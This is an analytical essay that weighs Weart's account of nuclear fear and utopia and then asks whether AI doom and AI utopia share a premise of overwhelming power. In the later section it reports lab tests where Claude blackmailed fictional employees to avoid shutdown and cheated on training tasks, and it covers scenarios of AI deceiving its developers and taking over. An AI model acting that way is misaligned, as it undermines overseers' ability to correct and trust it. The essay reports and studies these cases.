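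Franklin can therefore explain much of what Wells, Truman and Heinlein wrote without referring to alchemy. He is less able to explain the cancer cures and watered deserts, because a weapon that ends war does not also create abundance.

### Electricity and aeroplanes

Weart claims that people attached myths of divine secrets and cosmic apocalypse to nuclear energy "far more" than to any other technology. If people talked about electricity or flight in a similar way, the word "transmutation" can't have made much difference.

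Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871) offers a very close parallel, 25 years before the discovery of radioactivity. In it, an underground people controls a force called vril, which resembles electricity. Vril lights their cities, drives their machines and heals the sick. A child holding a rod of it could shatter a fortress, and these people have given up war because two armies equipped with it would annihilate each other. The healing ray, the perfect city, the irresistible weapon and the peace that follows all come from one hidden power. Weart could fairly reply that Bulwer-Lytton was steeped in the occult and had already written a novel about the elixir of life. But in that case, the old image was linked to something like electricity first, so atomic transmutation was not a necessary "doorway".

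People also made extravagant promises about flight. Joseph Corn showed in *The Winged Gospel* (1983) that many Americans expected the aeroplane to bring peace and equality, and wrote about it in openly religious language. One enthusiast, Alfred Lawson, predicted that a superior kind of human would evolve to live permanently in the upper air. Others expected aircraft to destroy civilisation, as Wells did in *The War in the Air*. Aviation therefore inspired both utopian and apocalyptic predictions, although nobody seems to have feared that an aeroplane would destroy the planet itself.

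These examples show that such talk was not unique to the atom, but they can't show whether it was equally common elsewhere. Weart has some evidence that nuclear technology is exceptional. In surveys from around 1990, Americans and Japanese dreaded reactor accidents as much as nuclear war, and more than any other modern risk. But those people had lived through the Cold War and Chernobyl, so their answers are weak evidence of what people felt in 1910, and the surveys measured only dread.

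### A break in history

The historian Gabrielle Hecht focuses more on who calls nuclear technology exceptional than on whether it is. *Africa and the Nuclear World* (Hecht, 2009) describes how both supporters and opponents treated it as unlike anything humans had made before. Breaking the building blocks of matter seemed to imply a break in history, a "nuclear age". Hecht has called such claims "rupture talk". Supporters used them to win money and prestige for their countries, and opponents used them to stress the urgency of the danger. The two sides differed over whether nuclear things were "salvation or depravity", but they agreed about how much was at stake.

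If Hecht is right, the ideas of nuclear paradise and nuclear doom can share a premise without having a common origin, because both sides had something to gain from insisting that the atom changed everything. She doesn't think this claim was only talk, and she accepts that enough atomic explosions could destroy the planet.

Her own research on uranium miners causes some difficulty for Weart. Miners breathe in radon, a radioactive gas, and in 1963 Duncan Holaday of the US Public Health Service told a conference in Vienna that they received more internal radiation than any other workers in the nuclear industry. The AEC was the only legal buyer of American uranium, but it insisted that the mines were ordinary workplaces and left them to state inspectors and other agencies. The United States had no national exposure limit until 1967, and dozens of miners died of lung cancer and other diseases.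 The French atomic agency treated its mines as nuclear sites from the start, and by 1962 it had collected 35,000 radon samples, while Holaday's service had collected 6,000. As late as 1995, a US government report on proliferation listed no nuclear activities in Gabon, Niger or Namibia, which together produced more than a quarter of the world's uranium.

Radon decaying in a miner's lungs is transmutation in the physicist's sense, and it gives off the rays that supposedly evoke so much ancient dread. Yet mines never became as strong a symbol of doom as the cooling tower. Weart could reply that an image depends on words and pictures, and that people in many places didn't call mines nuclear. That seems right, but it means that whoever decides what is called nuclear has considerable influence over what people fear.

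Hecht's account is limited too, because she dates nuclear exceptionalism from Hiroshima and so can't explain Soddy's earlier writing. *The Politics of Nuclear Energy and the Limits of Exceptionalism*, a conference abstract from August 2026, also objects that theories of nuclear politics tend to rely on moments of crisis. This is a fair warning for Weart as well. A historian who looks at August 1945 or March 1979 will certainly find people talking about the end of the world, but people didn't talk that way on most days.

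### After the hopes and fears came apart

A strict version of the single-image thesis, in which doom and paradise can't exist apart, is wrong. The paradise faded while the fear of war stayed strong, which should not have happened if reminding people of doom always reminded them of paradise. Most media frames of the 1970s and 1980s dealt with one side or neither, and Anders had already described a doom with nothing after it.

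Weart could defend a looser version, in which both ideas came from one source and later separated. He has some evidence that they stayed connected. According to Crease, he found that public concern about reactors declined in the years after Chernobyl. The accident had silenced the utopian claims and led to fewer new reactors, which gave the anti-nuclear movement less to oppose. So hope and fear declined together. But on this account they declined together because people had fewer reactors to praise or protest against, which can be explained without an archaic image.

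*The two faces of nuclear energy*, a paper from the US Council for Energy Awareness, an industry group, draws on opinion polls from the 1940s to the 1990s. It argues that images of promise and peril both persisted, and that people fitted new information into them. This suggests that the two images were less separate among the public than in the news. But a poll can show that some people are hopeful and others afraid even if nobody connects the two.

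Weart's account of the later decades is also hard to pin down. He told Crease that nuclear fear had declined after 1986. Two years later he told Matthews that the fears "went underground" and that underneath "the perceptions haven't really changed", pointing to the panic over Fukushima and to video games full of mutants. People may keep a fear they no longer talk about, but if open fear and silence both count as evidence for the image, it is hard to say what would count against it.

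### People who see high risk see low benefit

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the riskier people judge a technology to be, the less benefit they tend to see in it. They linked this to people's overall opinion of the technology, since someone who likes it sees much good and little harm in it.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea with two experiments. In one, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Some had unlimited time, and others had about five seconds per answer, which left little time to reason. The average correlation between their ratings of risk and benefit was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For nuclear power plants it was −0.07 and −0.30, though with so few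 students neither figure is reliably different from zero.

In the other experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. A passage saying that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it listed no advantages. Individual answers were much less consistent than these averages. Across all the texts, only half of the attempts to change a rating succeeded, and the other rating moved as predicted in fewer than half of those cases.

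*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. It confirmed the general result, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. It also cautioned that neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause.

At first sight this weakens Weart's case, because thinking about the danger seems to push the promise out of people's minds. The safety passage also left the students in Oregon less worried on average, which counts against the lesson he drew from Taiwan, that even soothing reminders make people anxious. But a paragraph read in a classroom is different from an official campaign for a reactor about to be built.

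But these studies are about individuals, and a culture can contain both images even if few individuals believe in both. Suppose half the population rates nuclear power 9 for risk and 2 for benefit, and the other half rates it 2 for risk and 9 for benefit. The correlation is −1, yet everyone in that society hears about both paradise and doom. If everyone instead rates it 9 for both, which is close to what Weart's image would produce, no correlation can be calculated because the ratings don't vary. The sign of the correlation therefore doesn't show whether a culture has a double-faced image.

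The students were also judging real technologies and their use to society, while Soddy and Wells were imagining future ones. A novelist can write about both ruin and paradise in one plot without expecting either to happen.

Most people may not have a vivid image of nuclear power. The Breakthrough Institute concludes from fifty years of research on attitudes that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and that their answers largely reflect their politics and identity. The institute favours nuclear power, so it may be inclined to see opposition as shallow. But if it is right, archaic images influence ordinary opinion less than Weart supposes.

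### Weart and his reviewers

Weart spent about fifteen years collecting material for the 1988 book, and Winkler admired its range, from Rutherford's experiments to Spider-Man. Kirkus Reviews praised the methodology as "protean", but the word also points to a weakness. Weart doesn't explain how he chose his examples, or how many of the texts he read had no trace of transmutation. With so much popular culture to choose from, a patient historian could probably find a hundred good examples of almost any theme. Publishers Weekly was less enthusiastic, writing that Weart "dabbles in psychology" and discusses symbols that "supposedly" pervade public thinking.

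Gail Russell, in The Christian Science Monitor, objected to how he treats the two sides. He says a lot about the images that opponents of reactors use and little about their arguments. He describes routine scientists as sensible and sociable, and "pseudo-scientists" as often the products of troubled childhoods. Russell thought this was his own version of the good atom and the bad atom. She also doubted his assurance that people could bury nuclear waste "with scant risk to persons in other regions". As evidence of real reasons to worry, she mentioned that Soviet officials had started five more Chernobyl-type reactors after the accident because it would have cost too much to stop building them.

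Weart's support for reactors does not make his history wrong, and he also criticizes their promoters for making "gorgeous promises that went far beyond fact". But his support may affect which fears he regards as irrational. Gordin notes that Weart spends much of the second half of the 2012 book arguing that reactors are safer than the alternatives, and attributes 10,000 early deaths a year to coal smoke. Such comparisons are useful for choosing a power station, but they don't show that people who distrust reactors are thinking about alchemy.

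In the interview with Matthews, Weart answered some of these points without mentioning his critics. He said newer work in neuroscience and social science adds to his earlier analysis without overturning it. He also said that citing numbers won't relieve people's anxiety, because much of it comes from a lack of trust in the authorities. He wanted them to earn trust through strict regulation, even if this meant closing old reactors. In 1991 he had suggested charging the producers of radioactive waste and giving the money to people living near it so they could hire their own experts.

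This is a reasonable answer to Russell, since it takes the opponents' distrust seriously. It also brings Weart closer to Gordin, because if people would worry less about better-run reactors, much of their fear is about the people in charge. Weart has not given a comparable answer about his selection of examples, which would require a different kind of research.

### How to test the explanations

Researchers could draw a random sample of newspaper and magazine articles about atomic energy, electricity, aircraft and explosives, published in several languages from about 1890 to 1965. They would replace the name of each technology with a neutral word, so that readers would not always know which technology an article was about. Two readers would independently score how extreme each article's promises and dangers are. They would also note whether the writer attributes both to the same power, uses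 words from alchemy or the Bible, gives figures for the energy, or works for someone with a stake in the subject.

Researchers would need a large sample. In Larson's samples from two newspapers, at most 21 of 255 items on radioactivity and X-rays dealt with power or military uses. At that rate, researchers would need nearly 5,000 items from the early decades to find 400 about energy or weapons. Suppose 80 of those 400 promised a perfect world and 80 warned of total destruction. If the two ideas were unrelated, about 16 items would contain both by chance. Finding 50 would show that writers connected them, and the details of those items would help explain why.

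| What the researchers might find | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Total promise and total danger appear together more often for the atom than for other technologies, especially in articles that mention alchemy | Single-image thesis |
| Extreme promises multiply in the months after frightening news | Compensation thesis |
| Extreme promises come mainly from people with reactors to sell or budgets to defend | Promotion |
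| The two appear together only where writers discuss releasing energy, and become less extreme when estimates of the energy fall | Physical explanation |
| The two appear together about equally often for every powerful technology, usually in religious language | Millenarian pattern |
| Supporters and opponents make equally large claims about a new age, and do so more often once states compete over the technology | Rupture talk |

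The researchers could find several of these results at once and then estimate how much each cause contributed in each period. They would still not know how readers interpreted the articles. To study that, they could adapt the Oregon experiment by giving people a frightening passage about an unfamiliar energy source and asking them to describe the world if the technology succeeded completely. Weart's thesis implies that frightened readers would imagine a more extreme success than other readers would, while the risk and benefit studies suggest they would imagine a more modest one.

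## Do AI doom and AI utopia rest on one premise of overwhelming power?

Hecht found that supporters and opponents of nuclear technology agreed about how much was at stake, and her explanation didn't depend on any old myth. Several writers have recently described a similar agreement about artificial intelligence. Some people expect AI to end disease and poverty, and others expect it to kill everyone. Both groups seem to share the overwhelming-power premise, the assumption that AI will be strong enough to remake the world.

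People who point out the agreement may be making any of three claims:

1. AI doom and AI utopia both assume overwhelming power.
2. Both forecasts descend from the same myths and science fiction.
3. Their common ground is a reason to believe neither.

Sharing a premise or an ancestry does not by itself discredit the two forecasts. People can draw opposite conclusions from a true premise. If a doctor tells a family that a drug is very strong, one relative may hope for a cure while another fears an overdose, and their agreement about its strength is no evidence that the drug is weak. A forecast can also be right even if it comes from an old story.

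### Power and control

Forecasts of AI doom and AI utopia both assume that AI becomes powerful enough to remake the world. If people can control it reliably, they can have the world they want. Otherwise, AI will remake the world in ways they did not choose, and they may not survive.

Let *p* be the probability that AI becomes this powerful, and *c* the probability that people control it reliably if it does.

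chance of utopia = *p* × *c*

chance of doom = *p* × (1 − *c*)

The table applies this to three imaginary people, with invented numbers.

| | Power (*p*) | Control (*c*) | Utopia | Doom | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful engineer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Alarmed critic | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5% | 85.5% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |

The engineer and the critic would vote for opposite policies, but they agree about how powerful AI could become. Evidence that AI is getting stronger should make both of them think doom and utopia are more likely and an ordinary future less likely. Evidence about whether people can control AI should make them think one extreme is more likely and the other less.

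### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written a long essay on each outcome. The hopeful one, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

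He is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a very small number of researchers make most of these discoveries. He thinks a large supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

Amodei says little about control in this essay because he assumes it in describing a world where "everything goes right". An aligned AI, one whose aims fit those of the people it serves, would not want to break laws or harm anyone. If the AI is unaligned, he writes, "we're back to talking about risks".

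Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about those risks. He repeats his definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he thinks the country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

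So Amodei does base both forecasts on the same premise of overwhelming power, and they differ in what happens to control of AI. He had more or less said so in 2024, when he wrote that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be.

The later essay also shows that controlling AI is not enough for utopia. Amodei sorts the risks into five groups, and only one involves an AI with dangerous aims of its own. In the others, the AI may do exactly what people ask. Terrorists could use it to kill on a huge scale. A dictator could use it to dominate everyone else, and its perfect obedience would make the dictator's position stronger. Companies could use it to replace most workers, or science could advance too fast for society to adapt.

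The formula therefore needs another factor, *g*, for the probability that the people in control use AI well and share the benefits. The chance of utopia becomes *p* × *c* × *g*. If *g* is one half, the hopeful engineer's 72 per cent falls to 36. The other 36 per cent is the chance of an outcome that may be very bad for most people even though humans still control AI.

### "If Anyone Builds It"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think attempts to control a superintelligence would almost certainly fail. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they explain that engineers make AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system does well in training, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's aims off those numbers afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made this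 way would have aims that nobody intended. Whatever those aims were, the energy and materials that people need to live would probably be useful to it, and it would win any conflict over them. They want governments to halt work towards superintelligence worldwide.

In the formula, they put power close to 1 if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, and control close to 0. MIRI also recognises the other branch. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), MIRI's 2025 statement *The Problem* treats AI as a powerful force for good if people align it properly and as a catastrophe if they don't.

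Yudkowsky has held both views. In 2000 he founded the organisation that became MIRI to bring about superintelligence sooner, because he expected it to be good for everyone. Within a few years, without lowering his estimate of its power, he decided that it would not be good by default and that nobody knew how to make it so.

Amodei's disagreement with this kind of pessimism is also about control. Pessimists argue that an AI trained on many tasks will learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and will then seek power everywhere. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that AI models pick up a range of humanlike characters from their training texts, instead of pursuing one narrow goal.

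Amodei does accept a weaker version of the worry, because the models behave in ways nobody predicted. In one laboratory test, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it ways to do so. It cheated, and then became destructive in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this example because nobody foresaw the problem, and Amodei could cite it because a change of wording was enough to fix it.

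Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Prospect counts among the "AI prophets", put both outcomes into one scenario, *AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025. The story splits into two endings after a company finds evidence that its best AI is deceiving it. In one ending, the company presses on, people grow rich for a few years, and the AI kills them in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can trust, and the world prospers, although a small committee holds a worrying share of the power.

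The two outcomes may not need the same amount of power, though. An AI would have to be extremely good at biology to cure Alzheimer's disease, but it would not have to defeat everyone who resisted it, as it would to take over the world. Amodei's single definition includes both abilities because he assumes that his geniuses are brilliant at everything. If AI turned out to be brilliant at science but mediocre at strategy, much of the utopia could arrive with little risk of a takeover.

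### Optimists who doubt the power

Many people who are calm about AI don't share the premise of overwhelming power. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used AI models to break each guest's argument into premises and compared optimists with pessimists. On the risk of human extinction, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.

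When two guests disagreed, the researchers looked for the root of the disagreement. About 40 per cent of the roots were claims about causes and 26 per cent were forecasts, both well above their share of the arguments as a whole. Only 11 per cent concerned values. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. They have a low *p* in the formula, so they are not utopians who share the doomers' premise.

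The computer scientist Yann LeCun is a less clear case, because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks that many competing AI systems will keep one another in check, much as spam filters catch spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, replies in effect that a species gets no second chance after extinction. They seem to agree that AI will become very powerful but disagree about how fast, and about whether people could recover from a failure.

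Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and a guest who thinks extinction unlikely may not expect a golden age either. The investor Marc Andreessen, a purer utopian, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared this manifesto with MIRI's statement and found that Andreessen dismisses fears of AI as old tropes about Frankenstein and the Terminator. He accepts that AI will be powerful but hardly considers that people might lose control of it.

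Oldenburg and Papyshev's third text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose members reject both visions. They want communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, and they care most about surveillance, worker exploitation and other existing harms. The two most dramatic positions on AI therefore share the premise, but not everyone in the debate does.

### Talos, robots and the age of miracles

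Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, traces the premise of overwhelming power back to Pandora and to Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth. In such stories, people make an artificial being that either turns on them, like the robots of Čapek's *R.U.R.* and the computer HAL 9000, or serves them, like Data in *Star Trek* and C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Schmer-Galunder writes that this inheritance "may explain" why doomers and their opponents both accept that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and argue only over whether it brings extinction or flourishing.

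"May" is the right word, since a resemblance between *R.U.R.* and a forecast doesn't show that the forecaster got the idea there. "Inevitable" is more doubtful, because people can believe that a technology would be overwhelmingly powerful without believing that somebody must build it. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, begin their title with "If" and spend much of their effort trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Amodei, by contrast, writes that the creation of AI probably became inevitable when humanity invented the transistor, and that stopping it is "fundamentally untenable".

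Bender (2026), a linguist, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that scientists who talk earnestly about thinking machines rely on their listeners' familiarity with science fiction. She also objects that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text. If she is right, success in one of these fields is weak evidence of success in the others, and adding up the successes makes AI look stronger than it is. This is a good objection to loose talk about what "AI" will do, but it has less force against Amodei's forecast, because he describes a single system and lists what it must be able to do.

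Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, goes furthest in using the origins of these ideas to discredit them. Torres quotes a recent video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, and that people could create "an age of miracles". In the 2024 essay, Amodei had also promised "biological freedom", meaning control over one's weight, appearance and reproduction. Torres links this to "morphological freedom", a slogan of the Extropians, a group that wanted to transform human beings with technology. Torres concludes that the talk of cures is marketing and that the real aim is to replace humanity.

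The two slogans do resemble each other. "An age of miracles" is also in tension with Amodei's complaint in 2024 about people who discuss AI like prophets leading their followers to salvation. His account of AI as a "rite of passage", with a "hugely better world on the other side", is close to the old story of an ordeal before perfection, except that he wants humanity to avoid the catastrophe instead of being purified by it. But none of this bears on whether AI will cure Alzheimer's disease, which could still happen on time even if Torres is right about Amodei's influences and motives.

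A belief's origin counts against it only when the believer has no better reason to hold it. August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail, like the alchemists' Ouroboros that Soddy also admired. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves in experiments. Somebody who expects superintelligence purely because of *Star Trek* should become less confident on realising this, but Amodei gives other reasons, and a critic has to answer those.

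The origin of the premise does matter in a more limited way. Outsiders tend to find a claim more believable when fierce opponents agree on it. If the opponents learned it from the same novels, or from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently.

The stories might also affect how AI behaves. Companies train their models on text that includes many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and Amodei worries that a model could learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. If so, the old plots would help cause the disaster they describe, and a shared ancestry would be a reason to take the forecast of doom more seriously.

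In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares *Machines of Loving Grace* with *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Both men deny being prophets but still make prophecies. Both present powerful AI as the next step in history, mention the risks within a hopeful story, and make their own kind of company seem indispensable. Barkett thinks this reflects the position of such companies more than the personality of their leaders, but two essays are limited evidence for that conclusion.

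Barkett asks how people outside the companies could challenge the predictions, and expressly sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. That is a sensible use of the evidence, because a commercial interest is a reason to check a claim but doesn't refute it. Commercial interest also can't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares, who sell no AI and want to shut down the industry's most advanced work, share the belief in AI's overwhelming power.

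### Why capability may not become power

The most direct way to discredit both forecasts is to show that their shared premise is false. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, try to do this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They observe that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as something like a separate species. They prefer to see it as a tool like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took time.

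Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, mainly because each step from the laboratory to widespread use can only happen so fast. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. People would have time to adapt and would stay in charge, and more and more of their work would consist of supervising AI.

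In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a corner of the chart, because they see huge potential and give the obstacles little weight. People who want to protect existing institutions from AI are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think organisations will change more slowly than the technology.

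One of their examples is medicine. Suppose a new drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. An AI that discovers drugs ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 7.5, and even instant discovery would leave seven years of testing. Amodei hopes for a century of progress in a decade, which is ten times the usual speed, so testing would have to become much faster too. He could reply that AI can discover many drugs at once. Each would still take about seven years, but after that far more would arrive every year, if hospitals could find enough patients for the trials.

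Amodei takes the obstacles more seriously than his place on the chart suggests. In 2024 he listed slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the limits of physics. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and named nuclear power as a technology that worked but achieved less than it could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about speed, which evidence can settle. He expects AI to find ways around most obstacles within five to ten years, while they expect the obstacles to last for decades.

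The obstacles that critics cite also seem to reduce the chance of a quick utopia more than the chance of a disaster. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, but that requirement doesn't stop an attacker from releasing a virus or breaking into a power grid. An AI trying to seize control would face some physical limits, since it has no body and would need machines or people to act for it. Those limits would matter less if, as Amodei argues, it could take over existing robots or pay people.

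### The forecast and the results of 2026

Believers in the premise can reply that it is an empirical forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) bases it on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power. He writes that more than ten years of evidence supports these laws, and that if they hold for another year or two, his country of geniuses is likely to arrive.

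The best-known paper on scaling laws, which Amodei co-wrote in 2020, measured something narrower. It tracked how well language models predict the next piece of a text, and found that their error shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the error by about 11 per cent:

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

This equation describes prediction and does not cover curing diseases or defeating armies. To get from better prediction to general ability, Amodei relies on the observation that models that predict text better have also become better at almost every mental task anyone has measured. To get from ability to overwhelming power, he has to assume that ability will overcome real-world obstacles fairly quickly.

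The forecast can at least be proved wrong. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, though it could take much longer. By December 2026, AI systems met some parts of his definition, which included the ability to prove unsolved theorems. In January 2026 he wrote that they were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems, and they have since solved several famous ones. They also write most of the code at the major AI companies, although four years earlier they could hardly write a coherent line.

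AI looks further from meeting other parts of the definition. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended research on AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This matters for the premise because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI that improves AI.

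Mathematics is unusually well suited to machines that learn by trial and error because a computer can check a proof. It takes longer to check whether a new cancer treatment prolongs life or a peace plan will last. So the results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI's abilities are growing fast, weaker evidence that it will soon be able to do everything on Amodei's list, and still weaker evidence that it will remake the world. The rejected papers aren't conclusive either, since they show what AI agents could do at one moment. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

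### Harm and benefit without superintelligence

Some disasters would require a much less powerful AI than the premise assumes. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make weapons from anthrax and Ebola but lacked the skill. Amodei fears an AI that could coach such a group through each difficult step over weeks or months. The AI would only have to be a patient and expert tutor, because the power to kill millions would come from the germ.

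People could also lose influence gradually, without any attack. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Amodei argues that democracy works partly because governments and the rich need the rest of the population to keep the economy running. If AI did most of the work, ordinary people would lose that leverage, and a few very wealthy people could direct policy. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 per cent of the American economy, and that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, is already a larger share.

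This would still require very capable AI that is cheap enough to replace most workers. But no single system would have to outwit humanity, and everyone could keep control of their own machines while society as a whole lost control of its direction. In the simple formula, people either have control or lack it, so it leaves this case out.

Not all of AI's benefits depend on overwhelming power either. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Kapoor and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which are already safer than human drivers. Ordinary research might defeat most diseases in a century or two. For this part of the utopia, overwhelming power would mainly add speed, which people who are ill now have good reason to care about.

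### Do the same people expect both?

Under the formula, if people disagree mostly about how powerful AI will be, those who expect great benefits should also tend to expect great harm. If they agree about its power but disagree about control, those who expect great benefits should tend to expect less harm. The risk and benefit studies found the second pattern for existing technologies, though they did not cover outcomes as extreme as extinction or utopia.

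In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent, or roughly a third of all the researchers, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes.

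This suggests that many experts have both extremes in mind, as expected if the two share a premise. But 5 per cent is a low threshold, and respondents had to assume that machines would one day match humans at every task. The survey shows what researchers expect from very capable AI, not how many of them think it is coming soon.

The American public is gloomier about AI than experts are. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. A positive effect was expected by 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public. Among the experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 per cent of the public. Only 15 per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 per cent of the public.

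Most of the remaining 38 per cent in each group said they were equally excited and concerned. Pew's question doesn't measure how large they expected the benefits and harms to be. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and then destroy civilisation could give the same answer as someone who expects slightly better search results and slightly more spam.
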